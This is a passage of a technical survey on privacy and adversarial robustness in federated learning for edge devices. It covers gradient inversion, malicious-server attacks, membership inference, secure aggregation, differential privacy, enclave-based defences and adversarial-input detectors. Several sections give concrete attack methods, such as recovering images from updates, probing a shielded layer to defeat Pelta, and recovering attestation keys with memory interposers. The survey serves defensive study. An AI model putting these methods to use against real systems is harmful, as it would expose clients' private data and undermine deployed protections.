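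In FedAvg, clients send new weights instead of gradients. The server can recover the gradients by subtracting the new weights from the old ones and dividing by the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. If a weight moves from 0.50 to 0.54 at a learning rate of 0.1, its gradient was −0.4. An attacker who intercepts the weights has to know or estimate the learning rate (*Differential Privacy*, 2025). The calculation is exact if the client took one local step. After several steps, it gives the sum of gradients that the client computed at different weights.

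When an update covers several training steps, the attacker can simulate the client's training on the dummy images. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-100, attacks without simulation reached 10.5 to 11.6 dB, while attacks that simulated training with the client's exact settings reached 11.5 to 15.2 dB. They conclude that FedAvg itself resists gradient matching. However, *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022) reports a simulation-based attack that recovered more than half of the clients' images in some tests, compared with 10% for earlier methods. It is realistic to assume that the attacker knows the client's settings, since the server normally chooses them.

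Guo and colleagues advise engineers to use both larger batches and more local steps, but these can conflict when a client has a fixed number of images. In their test with one local epoch and exact simulation, PSNR rose from 12.0 dB at a batch size of 1 to 14.5 dB at 16, presumably because larger batches meant fewer steps to simulate.

Sending fewer weights also gives only partial protection. Guo and colleagues tested a vision transformer in which clients trained only small added matrices, as in Lorica. They still recovered low-resolution images fairly well but failed on high-resolution ones.

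### Servers that alter the model

The attacks described so far assume an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the protocol and analyses what it receives. A malicious server changes the model before sending it out, so that the updates reveal more. According to *Hear No Evil* (2025), researchers are interested in such attacks because local training limits passive attacks.

One attack, Robbing the Fed, inserts a fully connected layer at the front of the network. Its neurons all measure the same property, such as brightness, but activate at different thresholds. Suppose the thresholds include 0.3 and 0.4, and a batch contains one image with a brightness of 0.35 and others at 0.6 or above. All the images activate the 0.3 neuron, and all but the darkest activate the 0.4 neuron. Subtracting the 0.4 neuron's gradients from the 0.3 neuron's leaves only the darkest image's contribution, and the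 division from the earlier example recovers its pixels.

With 1,000 thresholds and batches of 64, Guo and colleagues recovered 60 or 61 of 64 images exactly on three datasets. If 64 images fall at random into 1,000 equally likely brightness ranges, about 60 will have a range to themselves, so this result is close to what chance predicts. But the extra layer is hard to hide because, for colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, it needs about 150 million weights, more than ten times as many as ResNet-18 has.

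Other attacks change only the model's weights, not its architecture. Fishing, for example, lowers the model's confidence in one class so that images of that class dominate the gradient. The resulting gradient is almost that of a single image, whatever the batch size, and the server then applies gradient matching to it.

Guo and colleagues consider malicious servers impractical because clients can detect the changes they make. *The Gradient Puppeteer* (2025) claims that its attack covers every image in a batch and evades clients' checks. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) tested lightweight checks for improbable weight patterns and unusual changes in loss or gradients. They report in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that clients can detect even recent attacks designed for stealth. Client-side checks can protect a camera fleet against an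 intruder on the server, but the company that runs the server usually also writes the vehicles' software and could leave the checks out.

### Which attacks work in realistic settings

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested gradient inversion attacks by an honest-but-curious server on modern image models. They gave the attacker favourable conditions, including known labels, a single local step and, in most tests, a single image per update.

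Batch normalisation layers can also make the attack stronger. These layers keep a running average of batch statistics that, by default, combines 90% of the old value with 10% of the current batch's value. An attacking server knows the old value because it sent it to the client. If it sent a mean of 0.50 and receives 0.53, the client's batch mean was 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The server then looks for an image that matches both the gradient and these statistics.

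| Model and data | Images per update | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T, ImageNet | 2 | Almost entirely noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T, MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1 | Noise or faint colours |
| Swin-T and SwinV2-T, adapted to CIFAR-10 | 1 | Accurate images |
| ResNet-18 with normalisation before each convolution, CIFAR-10 | 16 | Recognisable content |
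| ResNet-18 with normalisation after each convolution, CIFAR-10 | 16 | No meaningful content |
| Three object detectors (YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet, DETR) | 1 | Noise or faint colours |

The detectors resisted attack when clients trained them normally. YOLOv8-nano leaked faint shapes when its normalisation layers used fixed statistics, which is not how engineers usually train it.

To check whether attacks failed because of a poor search, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each step they tested whether moving towards the image lowered the matching loss more than any of ten random moves of the same size. For the three detectors in normal training, a random move lowered the loss more in 88% to 97% of cases, so the loss gives an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance. A good result on this test doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because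 ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T passed it on CIFAR-10 and still resisted attack.

Valadi and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is unlikely in modern configurations, even from single-image updates. Their evidence is limited because, although they tested several models, they used only one target per setting and judged success partly by eye. Their similarity score (SSIM, where 1 means identical) was only slightly higher for the partial success on Swin-T (0.387) than for the failure on ConvNeXt-T (0.343). They also warn that the results do not cover small networks with low-resolution images, which are common in medicine and resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. Many edge models are also small, and a sign classifier may work on crops not much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

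The tests also exclude attackers who use a generative model to fill in plausible detail. Valadi and colleagues argue that such a model needs knowledge of the clients' data, but *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) uses one trained on an unrelated dataset and reports realistic and faithful reconstructions. Realism alone is weak evidence of leakage from the gradient. When Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, one generator-based attack still produced convincing pictures of the correct class, because the generator supplied the details and the label supplied the class.

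Uncertainty about these attacks has affected real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the project was not extended. Valadi and colleagues, who describe the case, acknowledge that it involved tables of patient data, while their own experiments used images.

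### Gradient inversion on chip images

Hardware assurance includes checking that a manufactured chip matches its design and contains no malicious circuits. Engineers photograph the chip's layers with an electron microscope and train a neural network to trace the circuits in the images. Companies have few such images and don't want to show them to competitors, so federated learning looks attractive.

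Lee, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, tested federated learning on synthetic microscope images of 32-nanometre chips. They scored the traced circuits by their overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is a perfect match. A client training alone on 10 images reached 0.935, nine clients training together with 10 images each reached 0.955, and central training on all 90 images reached 0.957. The companies would therefore gain nearly all the benefit of pooling their data.

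The researchers then attacked updates from their U-Net, a network that labels every pixel. The server estimated the gradient from the change in weights, then searched for an image that would produce the same gradient. The search minimised a loss that combined the squared difference between the two gradients with their difference in direction. Unlike an earlier attack on this type of network, this one did not need the correct circuit tracing.

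Over 100 images, the average PSNR was 10.9 dB and the average SSIM was 0.29. Both scores are weak, and the PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of nearly 30% of the brightness range. Lee and colleagues nevertheless call even the worst reconstruction recognisable, and say that a partial image could reveal a chip's manufacturing generation or the size of its connections. They did not test whether an engineer could read such details from the reconstructions, and the pixel error can't show this either. The circuits and background in these images have average brightnesses of 135 and 75 out of 255, so a uniform grey picture could have a lower error than the reconstructions while showing no circuit.

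The attack also used easier conditions than the training experiment. Each attacked update came from one image, whereas clients in the training experiment made ten local steps on ten images before sending one. The study is good evidence that a single-image update from this network leaks some structure, but it does not measure leakage from the federated system that scored 0.955.

### Membership inference

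In federated learning, an attacker attempting membership inference can track the model's loss on a photograph over time as well as measure it on the finished model, because participants receive a new version every round. The server can also measure how each vehicle's update changes the loss. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.2 after vehicle A's update and hardly changes after the others', A probably trained on that photograph or a very similar one.

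Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues say that non-IID data increase the risk, because attackers can exploit differences between clients' data. Zhu and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which a classifier trained on gradients detected whether a batch contained a certain record, or any record with a certain property (property inference). A competitor might use property inference to learn which manufacturing process a chip company uses, without recovering any image.

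### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the server by adding random numbers, called masks, that cancel when the server sums the updates. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 4, 7 and −2. Each pair agrees on a secret mask: 15 for A and B, 8 for A and C, and 30 for B and C. One client in each pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Calculation | Message |
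|---|---|---|
| A | 4 + 15 + 8 | 27 |
| B | 7 − 15 + 30 | 22 |
| C | −2 − 8 − 30 | −40 |
| Sum | 4 + 7 − 2 | 9 |

The server learns that the updates add up to 9. Real systems convert weights to whole numbers that wrap around at a large limit, as a clock does at 12, so each message looks like a random number.

If C loses its connection before sending its message, A's and B's messages add up to 49 instead of 11, because the masks they share with C no longer cancel. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each client splits the secret behind its masks into shares and distributes them before the round, so that a set minimum number of clients can reconstruct it. If C drops out, the others send their shares of C's secret to the server, which calculates C's masks and subtracts 8 + 30 = 38 from 49 to get 11.

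This creates a new risk if C was only slow, because when its message of −40 arrives, the server can add 38 and read C's update, −2. Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own and shares the secret behind it with the other clients too. For each client, the others reveal the shares that remove either its pairwise masks or its own mask, but never both. The update in a late message stays hidden unless enough clients collude with the server to break this rule.

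Secure aggregation does not limit what the sum reveals. If the server controls A and B, it can subtract their updates from the sum of 9 and learn that C sent −2. If the same vehicles take part every night and one is missing, the change in the sum gives a rough estimate of its usual contribution. In a keyboard model, the sum shows which words at least one participant typed. The sum does make passive reconstruction by gradient matching much harder, because it is like one very large batch.

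Guo and colleagues describe how a malicious server can undo this advantage by sending different weights to different clients. If every vehicle except one receives weights that produce gradients close to zero, the sum nearly equals the remaining vehicle's update. Clients could compare short digital fingerprints of the models they received, but this wouldn't help if the server had sent everyone the same manipulated model.

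### Differential privacy

Differential privacy also covers what the sum and the finished model reveal. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

Here, ε is a privacy parameter, not the perturbation budget of an adversarial example, and smaller values give stronger protection. The δ allows for a small probability that the limit set by ε fails, and engineers usually set it well below one divided by the number of people.

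Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a person's data was used. Ignoring δ, seeing the result can raise this to at most 73% if ε = 1, but to as much as 99.995% if ε = 10. A large ε may still give useful protection in practice, because real attacks are often weaker than the worst case, but the formal guarantee is then very weak.

In federated training, a round with differential privacy takes three steps:

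1. **Clipping:** Each client limits its update to length C by norm bounding. With C = 1, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. **Noise:** The server adds up the updates and adds a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. **Averaging:** The server divides the noisy sum by the number of clients and updates the model.

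Clipping ensures that the noise is large enough to hide any one client. For a single release with ε below 1, noise with standard deviation σ = C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε is sufficient, where C is the clipping limit. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, σ is 10.6 times C. Each round reveals a little more, so engineers have to add up the privacy loss over the whole training run. Choosing clients at random reduces the loss, because an attacker cannot be sure who took part in a given round.

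The guarantee depends on what counts as "one person's data". Clipping each image's gradient separately protects individual images, but it protects a vehicle's whole set of images much less. If the guarantee for one image is ε = 0.1 with δ = 0, the guarantee for a vehicle's 300 images is only ε = 30. Clipping the vehicle's complete update protects all its images together. This user-level protection is usually the right choice for a keyboard, since people type the same names and addresses many times.

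Clients can also add the noise themselves. If each of 100 clients adds noise with standard deviation σ, so that its update is fully protected, the noise in the sum has standard deviation 10σ. With secure aggregation, each client needs to add only 0.1σ for the sum to have noise of σ. The server never sees the sum without noise, but a client that doesn't add its share weakens the protection for everyone.

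### What these protections cost on edge devices

The noise needed for a given guarantee does not depend on the number of clients, so averaging over more clients makes it smaller relative to the useful update. For a model with a million weights and σ = C, the noise in the sum has a typical length of √1,000,000 × C, or 1,000C. Averaging reduces this to 0.1C with 10,000 phones, but only to 5C with 200 vehicles, which is at least five times the length of the average of the clipped updates. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, so the fleet could still learn something, but slowly and with lower accuracy.

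Differential privacy therefore suits large consumer apps better than small fleets. Google has used it with federated learning to train language models for Gboard, which can draw on many thousands of phones in a round. Privacy figures from different deployments are comparable only if the deployments protect the same unit (a record or a user), use a similar δ and make the same assumptions about who sees the updates before the noise is added.

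Noise can substantially reduce a model's accuracy even when it provides no formal privacy guarantee. Zhu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to gradients without clipping them and measured accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Change to the gradients | Accuracy | Stopped their attack? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | No |
| Noise at scale 0.0001 | 75.6% | No |
| Noise at scale 0.001 | 73.3% | No |
| Noise at scale 0.01 | 45.3% | Yes |
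| 16-bit numbers | 76.1% | No |
| 8-bit integers | 53.7% | Yes |

Setting more than 20% of the gradient's entries to zero also stopped the attack, and Zhu and colleagues considered this the most effective defence that left the training settings unchanged. The defence has no mathematical guarantee, and an attacker could adapt to it by matching only the entries that remain.

Differential privacy adds almost no communication, because a noisy update contains as many numbers as an ordinary one. Clipping a whole update takes one pass over the weights. Record-level protection requires more computation, because the device has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every image instead of one for the batch.

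Secure aggregation leaves accuracy almost unchanged, apart from small rounding errors, but requires more messages and computation. If 1,000 clients all share masks with each other, each client needs 999 masks. Clients can generate the masks from short shared secrets instead of sending them in full, but for a model with a million weights, each client still has to generate about a billion random numbers per round. If 100 clients drop out, the server has to reconstruct up to 90,000 masks. Later protocols reduce this work by pairing each client with only a small group of others.

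Devices also have to stay connected through several message exchanges, which is difficult for a vehicle in a car park with poor reception. Sen and Dasgupta note that many edge devices cannot run advanced cryptographic protocols without slowing their main task, and that energy use matters most for battery-powered sensors. A small sensor could leave the cryptography to a gateway, but the gateway would then see the sensor's unmasked update.

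## Hardware that hides weights, gradients and updates

A trusted execution environment (TEE) can hide client updates from the server's operator without the masks and extra messages of secure aggregation. A TEE on a client device can also hide parts of the model from a device owner who wants to craft adversarial inputs.

### Isolated memory, hardware keys and attestation

Other software cannot access the protected area of a TEE, often called an enclave, even if an intruder controls the operating system. Arm TrustZone provides such areas on many phones and embedded boards, and Intel SGX provides them on servers. AMD's SEV-SNP protects a whole virtual machine instead.

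A client that sends data to an enclave needs proof that the enclave runs the expected code. Attestation provides this proof in four steps:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a hash of the loaded code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single instruction.
2. The enclave generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in its own memory.
3. The hardware signs the hash and the public key, using a signing key that traces back to a secret in the chip.
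4. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the hash against the value it expects. If both are correct, it encrypts its data with the public key.

If a company changed its aggregation program to save every vehicle's update, the hash would change and the vehicles would stop sending updates. However, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that attestation typically proves only which program is running. A program that leaks data can pass the check, so someone also has to inspect the source code and confirm that it compiles to the program with that hash.

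Enclaves are often too small for a whole neural network. *PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) gives 16 MiB for the enclave on the HiKey 960 development board and 128 MB as an example for SGX. FedProphet estimates that training VGG16 takes 302 MB. TrustZone has no fixed limit, but larger enclaves give attackers more to attack. A device can swap data in and out of the enclave, but this swapping is the main reason enclaves run slowly, according to *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (2023). Designers therefore tend to protect only a few layers or train one layer at a time.

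### Pelta: hiding the first layers from the device's owner

Queyrut, Schiavoni and Felber propose a defence called Pelta in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning with Trusted Execution Environments*. It targets a client who follows the training protocol but uses its copy of the model to craft adversarial examples against other clients. PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

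∇ₓL = Jᵀ · δ

Here δ is the gradient with respect to the output of the first layers. J, the Jacobian, records how much each of those outputs changes when each pixel changes. Pelta hides J:

1. The defender chooses how many of the first layers to hide.
2. The device keeps their weights, intermediate results and derivatives inside the enclave.
3. Each image passes through the hidden layers in the enclave, and the other layers process the result in ordinary memory.
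4. An attacker who runs a backward pass obtains δ but cannot multiply it by Jᵀ.

Suppose the hidden part computes 3a − 2b + 5 from two pixels a and b, and δ is 0.4. The true gradient is (1.2, −0.8), so PGD would raise a and lower b. An attacker who knows only δ can't tell whether to raise or lower either pixel.

Queyrut and colleagues tested vision transformers (ViT) and two families of convolutional networks (ResNet and BiT). For each dataset, they attacked 1,000 images that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack was 100%. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The attacker replaced the missing factor with a random upsampling layer, which stretches δ to the size of the image. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically.

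| Model and data | PGD, no shield | PGD, shield | APGD, no shield | APGD, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16, CIFAR-10 | 1.2% | 99.2% | 0.0% | 90.6% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| BiT-M-R101x3, CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 0.0% | 93.9% | 0.0% | 86.5% |
| BiT-M-R152x4, ImageNet | 0.0% | 87.1% | 0.0% | 67.1% |

Even a random substitute works fairly well against the convolutional networks. Queyrut and colleagues explain that δ still carries spatial information in BiT models, while the hidden layer of a ViT mixes the pixels of each patch.

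They also attacked a pair of models, a ViT and a BiT, one of which is chosen at random to classify each image. On CIFAR-10, shielding both models raised accuracy under an attack designed for such pairs from 27.2% to 98.8%, about the same as accuracy under random noise. When the shield covered only the ViT, the attacker concentrated on the BiT and reduced that model's accuracy to 0.3%.

The shield needs little memory. It covers 1.34% of ViT-L/16, an estimated 15.16 MB, and less than 0.01% of the BiT models. The researchers calculated these figures because they only simulated the shield, by withholding values from the attack code. They did not measure speed on a device with TrustZone.

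The attacker in these tests did not try to learn the hidden layers. Queyrut and colleagues leave two stronger attacks to future work: training a substitute for the hidden layers, and starting from the published first layers of common models.

A simpler attack may be enough, because the output of the hidden layers has to leave the enclave for the rest of the network to use it. In the two-pixel example, the attacker can submit the images (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and read the outputs 5, 8 and 3. The differences from the first output, 3 and −2, are the entries of the hidden Jacobian. The shielded part of a ViT has the same form, since it multiplies the pixels of each patch by a matrix and adds constants. A colour patch of 16 × 16 pixels has 768 values, so at most 769 test images would reveal the matrix, and PGD could then use the true gradient. PGD requires only the combined effect of the hidden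 quantities, so the attack could work even if, as Queyrut and colleagues argue, the attacker can't recover those quantities with certainty.

### PPFL: training inside the client's enclave

PPFL uses enclaves to protect training data. The client's enclave trains the model and encrypts the update so that only an enclave on the server can read it. Neither the server's operator nor the device's owner sees the gradients needed for reconstruction attacks.

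PPFL trains one layer at a time so that training fits in a small enclave. FedProphet similarly trains one module at a time. In PPFL, finished layers may leave the enclave, but the last layer can stay inside because it reveals the most about who was in the training data.

Mo and colleagues compared PPFL with standard federated training on CIFAR-10. With PPFL, the precision of membership inference against AlexNet, an early image network, fell from 87.4% to 50.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and reconstructed images turned into noise. The researchers ran the privacy tests as simulations on ordinary graphics cards, so these results follow almost directly from the assumption that the enclave keeps its contents secret.

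The times come from a working prototype. Each PPFL round trains a single layer and takes roughly as long as a standard round for the whole network. Each time in the table is the total for one round per layer plus one for the final classifier. The batch size was one, so these times are an upper bound.

| Network | Standard round | PPFL, one round per layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 2,702 s | 6,497 s | 2.4 |
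| AlexNet | 3,793 s | 14,316 s | 3.8 |
| VGG9 | 2,890 s | 21,924 s | 7.6 |

Mo and colleagues also report overheads of up to 15% in processor time, 18% in memory and 21% in energy. Those figures compare one step of training a layer inside the enclave with the same step outside it, so they exclude the overhead of training the layers in sequence. On IID data, AlexNet needed 97 rounds of PPFL to match the accuracy of 150 rounds of standard federated learning, but VGG9 needed 171 rounds and 2.87 times the network traffic. On non-IID data, VGG9's accuracy peaked at about 55% after the second layer and ended at 38.35%.

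*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (2022) criticises PPFL for using the enclave constantly and training layers in sequence. Its own system, GradSec, runs much faster, according to *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024).

An enclave that runs the training code makes it harder for a client to send an arbitrary update, but it doesn't stop data poisoning. If a vehicle's owner labels stop signs as "80 km/h", the enclave will still train on the false labels.

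### Aggregation in server enclaves

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, describe a Google system that places the enclaves on the server. They say that TEEs are not widely available to apps on client devices, whereas Mo and colleagues call their presence widespread. The system works as follows:

1. A device downloads a task, an access policy and an attestation report from the ledger, an enclave that holds decryption keys. The policy lists the programs that may process the device's data, their privacy settings and how often each may run.
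2. The device checks the policy and the report. It encrypts its result, attaches the policy so that nobody can change it later, and uploads both.
3. When another enclave wants to process the upload, the ledger checks that enclave's attestation against the policy. If the policy allows the use, the ledger records it and releases the key.
4. Intermediate results stay encrypted. The last enclave adds the noise that differential privacy requires and releases only the total.

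Without the limit on repeated use, an operator could run the same query many times and average the answers. With 100 runs and fresh noise each time, the noise in the average would be ten times smaller. The operator can't erase the record by restarting the ledger, since a restart destroys the keys too.

The design also helps against an operator who surrounds one real client with fake ones, an attack that defeats secure aggregation. The enclave applies differential privacy to the sum, so the privacy guarantee holds even if all the other clients are fake.

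Google publishes the source code, so outsiders can rebuild the programs and compare their hashes. Clients can also require each approved program and policy to appear in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The system could also require an independent auditor's signature, but Eichner and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that the production system did not yet do so. Outsiders can therefore discover a bad policy, but no independent party has to approve it first.

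The overhead depends on the task. The ledger handles only keys, so its workload doesn't grow with the size of the uploads. Enclaves, however, can be slow to start because the hardware has to check their memory and produce the attestation.

Server enclaves can also train models too large to send to phones. Clients would then upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Because the data would leave the device, privacy would depend on the enclave and the policy.

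### TT-SEAL: encrypting the most revealing weights

*TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) protects a model stored in memory outside the main chip, where an attacker who has the device may be able to read it. Encrypting every weight slows the model down because the processor must decrypt the weights for each inference, so TT-SEAL encrypts only some of them.

One defence works on models compressed by tensor-train decomposition, which replaces a large table of weights with a product of smaller ones called cores. In two dimensions, a 1,000 × 1,000 table might become the product of a 1,000 × 10 table and a 10 × 1,000 table, reducing a million numbers to 20,000. Compression removes redundancy, so each remaining weight reveals more. With an older method of choosing which weights to encrypt, encrypting half of an ordinary ResNet-18 protected it as well as full encryption, but encrypting more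 than 90% of a compressed ResNet-18 did not match full encryption.

TT-SEAL scores each core's importance by how strongly the model's loss and outputs respond to changes in it. It finds the minimum total importance it must encrypt to keep an attacker's copy at most three percentage points more accurate than one built under full encryption. It then chooses the cores that reach this total with the fewest weights.

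In the tests, the attacker had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and could query the model. The attacker copied the readable weights into a substitute model, set the rest at random and trained it on the real model's outputs. The attacker then used an iterative version of FGSM to generate adversarial examples on the substitute. The table shows how often the real model misclassified these examples at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

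| Network | Share encrypted by TT-SEAL | Errors on unaltered images | Attack, middle layers readable | Attack, TT-SEAL | Attack, full encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.89% | 6.51% | 98.80% | 13.82% | 13.83% |
| MobileNetV2 | 15.92% | 7.88% | 89.43% | 14.69% | 14.80% |
| VGG-16 | 6.46% | 7.85% | 15.02% | 9.34% | 8.64% |

For ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, encrypting a small part of the model was as effective as encrypting all of it. The VGG-16 result is weaker evidence, because the attack did little damage even with the middle layers readable. Min and colleagues call that setting "white-box", but the first and last layers stayed encrypted and the attacker still used a substitute model. The comparison with full encryption also depends on the attacker's strength. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, even the fully encrypted ResNet-18 had an error rate of 34.79%.

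The researchers measured decryption time on a prototype FPGA processor running at 100 MHz. They report that decryption fell from 58% to 2.76% of ResNet-18's inference time, but the two percentages appear to have different denominators. TT-SEAL's decryption takes 4.87% as long as full decryption and makes up 2.76% of its total inference time, so the rest of inference takes 1.72 times as long as full decryption. Decryption's true share under full encryption is therefore about 37%, and the 58% is its ratio to the rest of the work. On these figures, TT-SEAL still shortens inference by a useful 35% or so compared with full encryption.

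### What attackers can do without the gradients

A shielded or encrypted model still makes the same mistakes. Queyrut and colleagues acknowledge that Pelta does not protect against black-box attacks, which do not use the hidden values.

Hiding gradients can still make attacks much harder. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a study that converted compiled phone models back into a form that allows gradients to be computed. PGD then succeeded in 89.03% of cases, compared with 10.23% for ordinary black-box attacks. Better black-box attacks narrow the gap. One method, which trained a substitute model on an app's outputs, had an average success rate of 66.60% across ten real apps. Another succeeded more than 70% of the time by identifying the public model the developers had started from. The studies attacked different models, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

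Hiding gradients therefore makes an attack harder without removing the vulnerability. The extra effort may deter someone who needs a new attack for every target. It matters less for a fleet of camera-equipped vehicles, where one successful sticker can fool them all. Adversarial training makes the model less likely to be fooled, and engineers could combine it with hardware that hides gradients.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe FakeNN as combating both adversarial attacks and theft, although they count no defences against adversarial attacks. FakeNN leaves a deliberately weakened network in ordinary memory and uses a small network inside the enclave to produce the accurate answer. This makes a stolen copy less useful, but attackers can still query the accurate model.

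### Physical attacks and side channels

Pelta, PPFL and Google's system all assume that data inside the enclave stays secret, and their threat models exclude side-channel and physical attacks. Eichner and colleagues say that physical attacks, such as reading signals on the wires between processor and memory, require great sophistication and have no known mitigation.

Such attacks have since become cheaper. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that use a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory modules. The memory encryption in these servers always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. WireTap and TEE.fail used this to recover keys that sign attestation reports. With such a key, an operator could run altered code outside any enclave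 and still send clients a report that looks genuine. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to protect against physical attacks of this kind.

In a guarded data centre, the attacker would need an insider with access to the machines. Eichner and colleagues argue that their privacy claims hold as long as either the hardware or the rest of the platform remains uncompromised. A vehicle's owner, however, can open the device and work on it for months. The 2025 attacks targeted server processors and don't show that TrustZone fails in the same way. But TrustZone alone does not encrypt memory, so a chip designer has to add encryption to protect data on the wires between the processor and memory.

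Side-channel attacks may not require opening the device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe an attack that identified network architectures from execution times on mobile graphics processors, with 97.2% accuracy even when developers had disguised the names of the operations. PGD requires the weights as well as the architecture, but knowing the architecture helps an attacker build a better substitute model.

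The damage from a broken enclave depends on where the enclave is. A vehicle owner who breaks the one in their vehicle exposes the model weights that the whole fleet shares, but other drivers' training data stay protected. An operator who breaks the enclave on the server exposes the updates of every client that uses it.

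## Accelerators that detect adversarial inputs

Hiding a model's gradients makes adversarial inputs harder to find but doesn't stop the model from misclassifying them. A detector checks each input, or the model's response to it, for signs of manipulation, so that the device can avoid acting on a suspicious result. Since 2017, several research groups have designed accelerators for this check, because in software it can take far longer than the classification itself.

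### Why checking every image is slow

*Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) reports that a software-only version of its detector had an overhead of 15.4 times the normal inference time on AlexNet and 50.7 times on ResNet50, a much deeper network. If a camera takes 30 pictures a second and its sign classifier normally needs 10 milliseconds for each, adding this detector would limit it to processing about six pictures a second with AlexNet and two with ResNet50.

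Most of the detector's overhead comes from sorting and storage, as the extra arithmetic comes to at most about 30% on AlexNet. The detector has to sort long lists of numbers, which is harder to spread over parallel units than multiplication. It also has to keep intermediate results that a network normally discards immediately, with a memory overhead of 9 to 420 times. A chip designer can add a sorting circuit next to the multipliers, or have the chip compare each intermediate result with a threshold as soon as it appears and store only a single bit.

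Separate circuits are also harder to interfere with. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) point out that a busy system can delay a software monitor, and an intruder who controls the software can disrupt it. A hardware monitor can respond within a fixed time whatever the software is doing.

### Extra networks that check the classifier

*DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) runs networks called defenders in parallel with the classifier. Each defender starts as a copy of the classifier. Further training pulls its internal features for each class towards a centre and pushes them away from the centres of other classes. For a new image, the defender measures the distance from the image's features to the centre of the class the classifier predicted.

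Suppose the features of 95% of ordinary "80 km/h" signs lie within 0.4 of their centre. If the classifier reads a stickered stop sign as "80 km/h" and its features lie 0.7 from that centre, the defender flags it. Another kind of defender rebuilds the image from small patches typical of the predicted class and flags it if the result is poor. Rouhani and colleagues train the defenders without adversarial examples, so the training does not depend on known attacks. When several defenders check the same layer, each one after the first is trained on images altered to push their features away from the previous defender's centres. The researchers do use known attacks to help set how much weight each defender's alarm carries.

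More defenders detect more attacks but need more computing power. On SVHN, the house-number dataset, an FPGA ran eight defenders at 1,400 images per second, while the Arm processor on an embedded board could run only one at that speed. Going from one defender to eight raised the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.76 to 0.96. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

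According to Gan and colleagues, DNNGuard, a 2020 design by Wang and colleagues, runs the classifier and a separate detection network on one accelerator. The two networks compete for the same circuits. In *HASI*, Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) criticise the high overhead of a dedicated detection network.

The detector can be much smaller if it reads the classifier's own intermediate results. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021) measures how much each layer's outputs change when an attack alters the image. It then attaches a two-layer detector where the change is large, such as at the seventh layer of a 19-layer network. If the detector flags an image, the chip skips the remaining layers and saves energy. That saving depends on attacks being common, because the chip runs the detector on every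 image, even if only one in 10,000 is adversarial.

### Ptolemy: comparing activation paths

Ptolemy detects adversarial inputs without a second network. It records which neurons contributed most to an answer and checks whether those neurons usually contribute to that answer. Gan and colleagues compare this to profiling a program by the sections of code that run for a given input.

The method works backwards from the predicted class. Each neuron's value is a sum of contributions from neurons in the layer before, and Ptolemy selects the smallest set of those neurons that together supply at least a fraction θ of that value. Suppose the output neuron for "80 km/h" has the value 2.0, from contributions of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. With θ = 0.5, the selected neurons must supply at least 1.0. The largest contribution is only 0.9, but the two largest add up to 1.5, so the two neurons that supply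 them count as important. Ptolemy repeats the selection for each of these neurons and continues back to the first layer. Even with θ = 0.9, usually fewer than 5% of a network's neurons are important.

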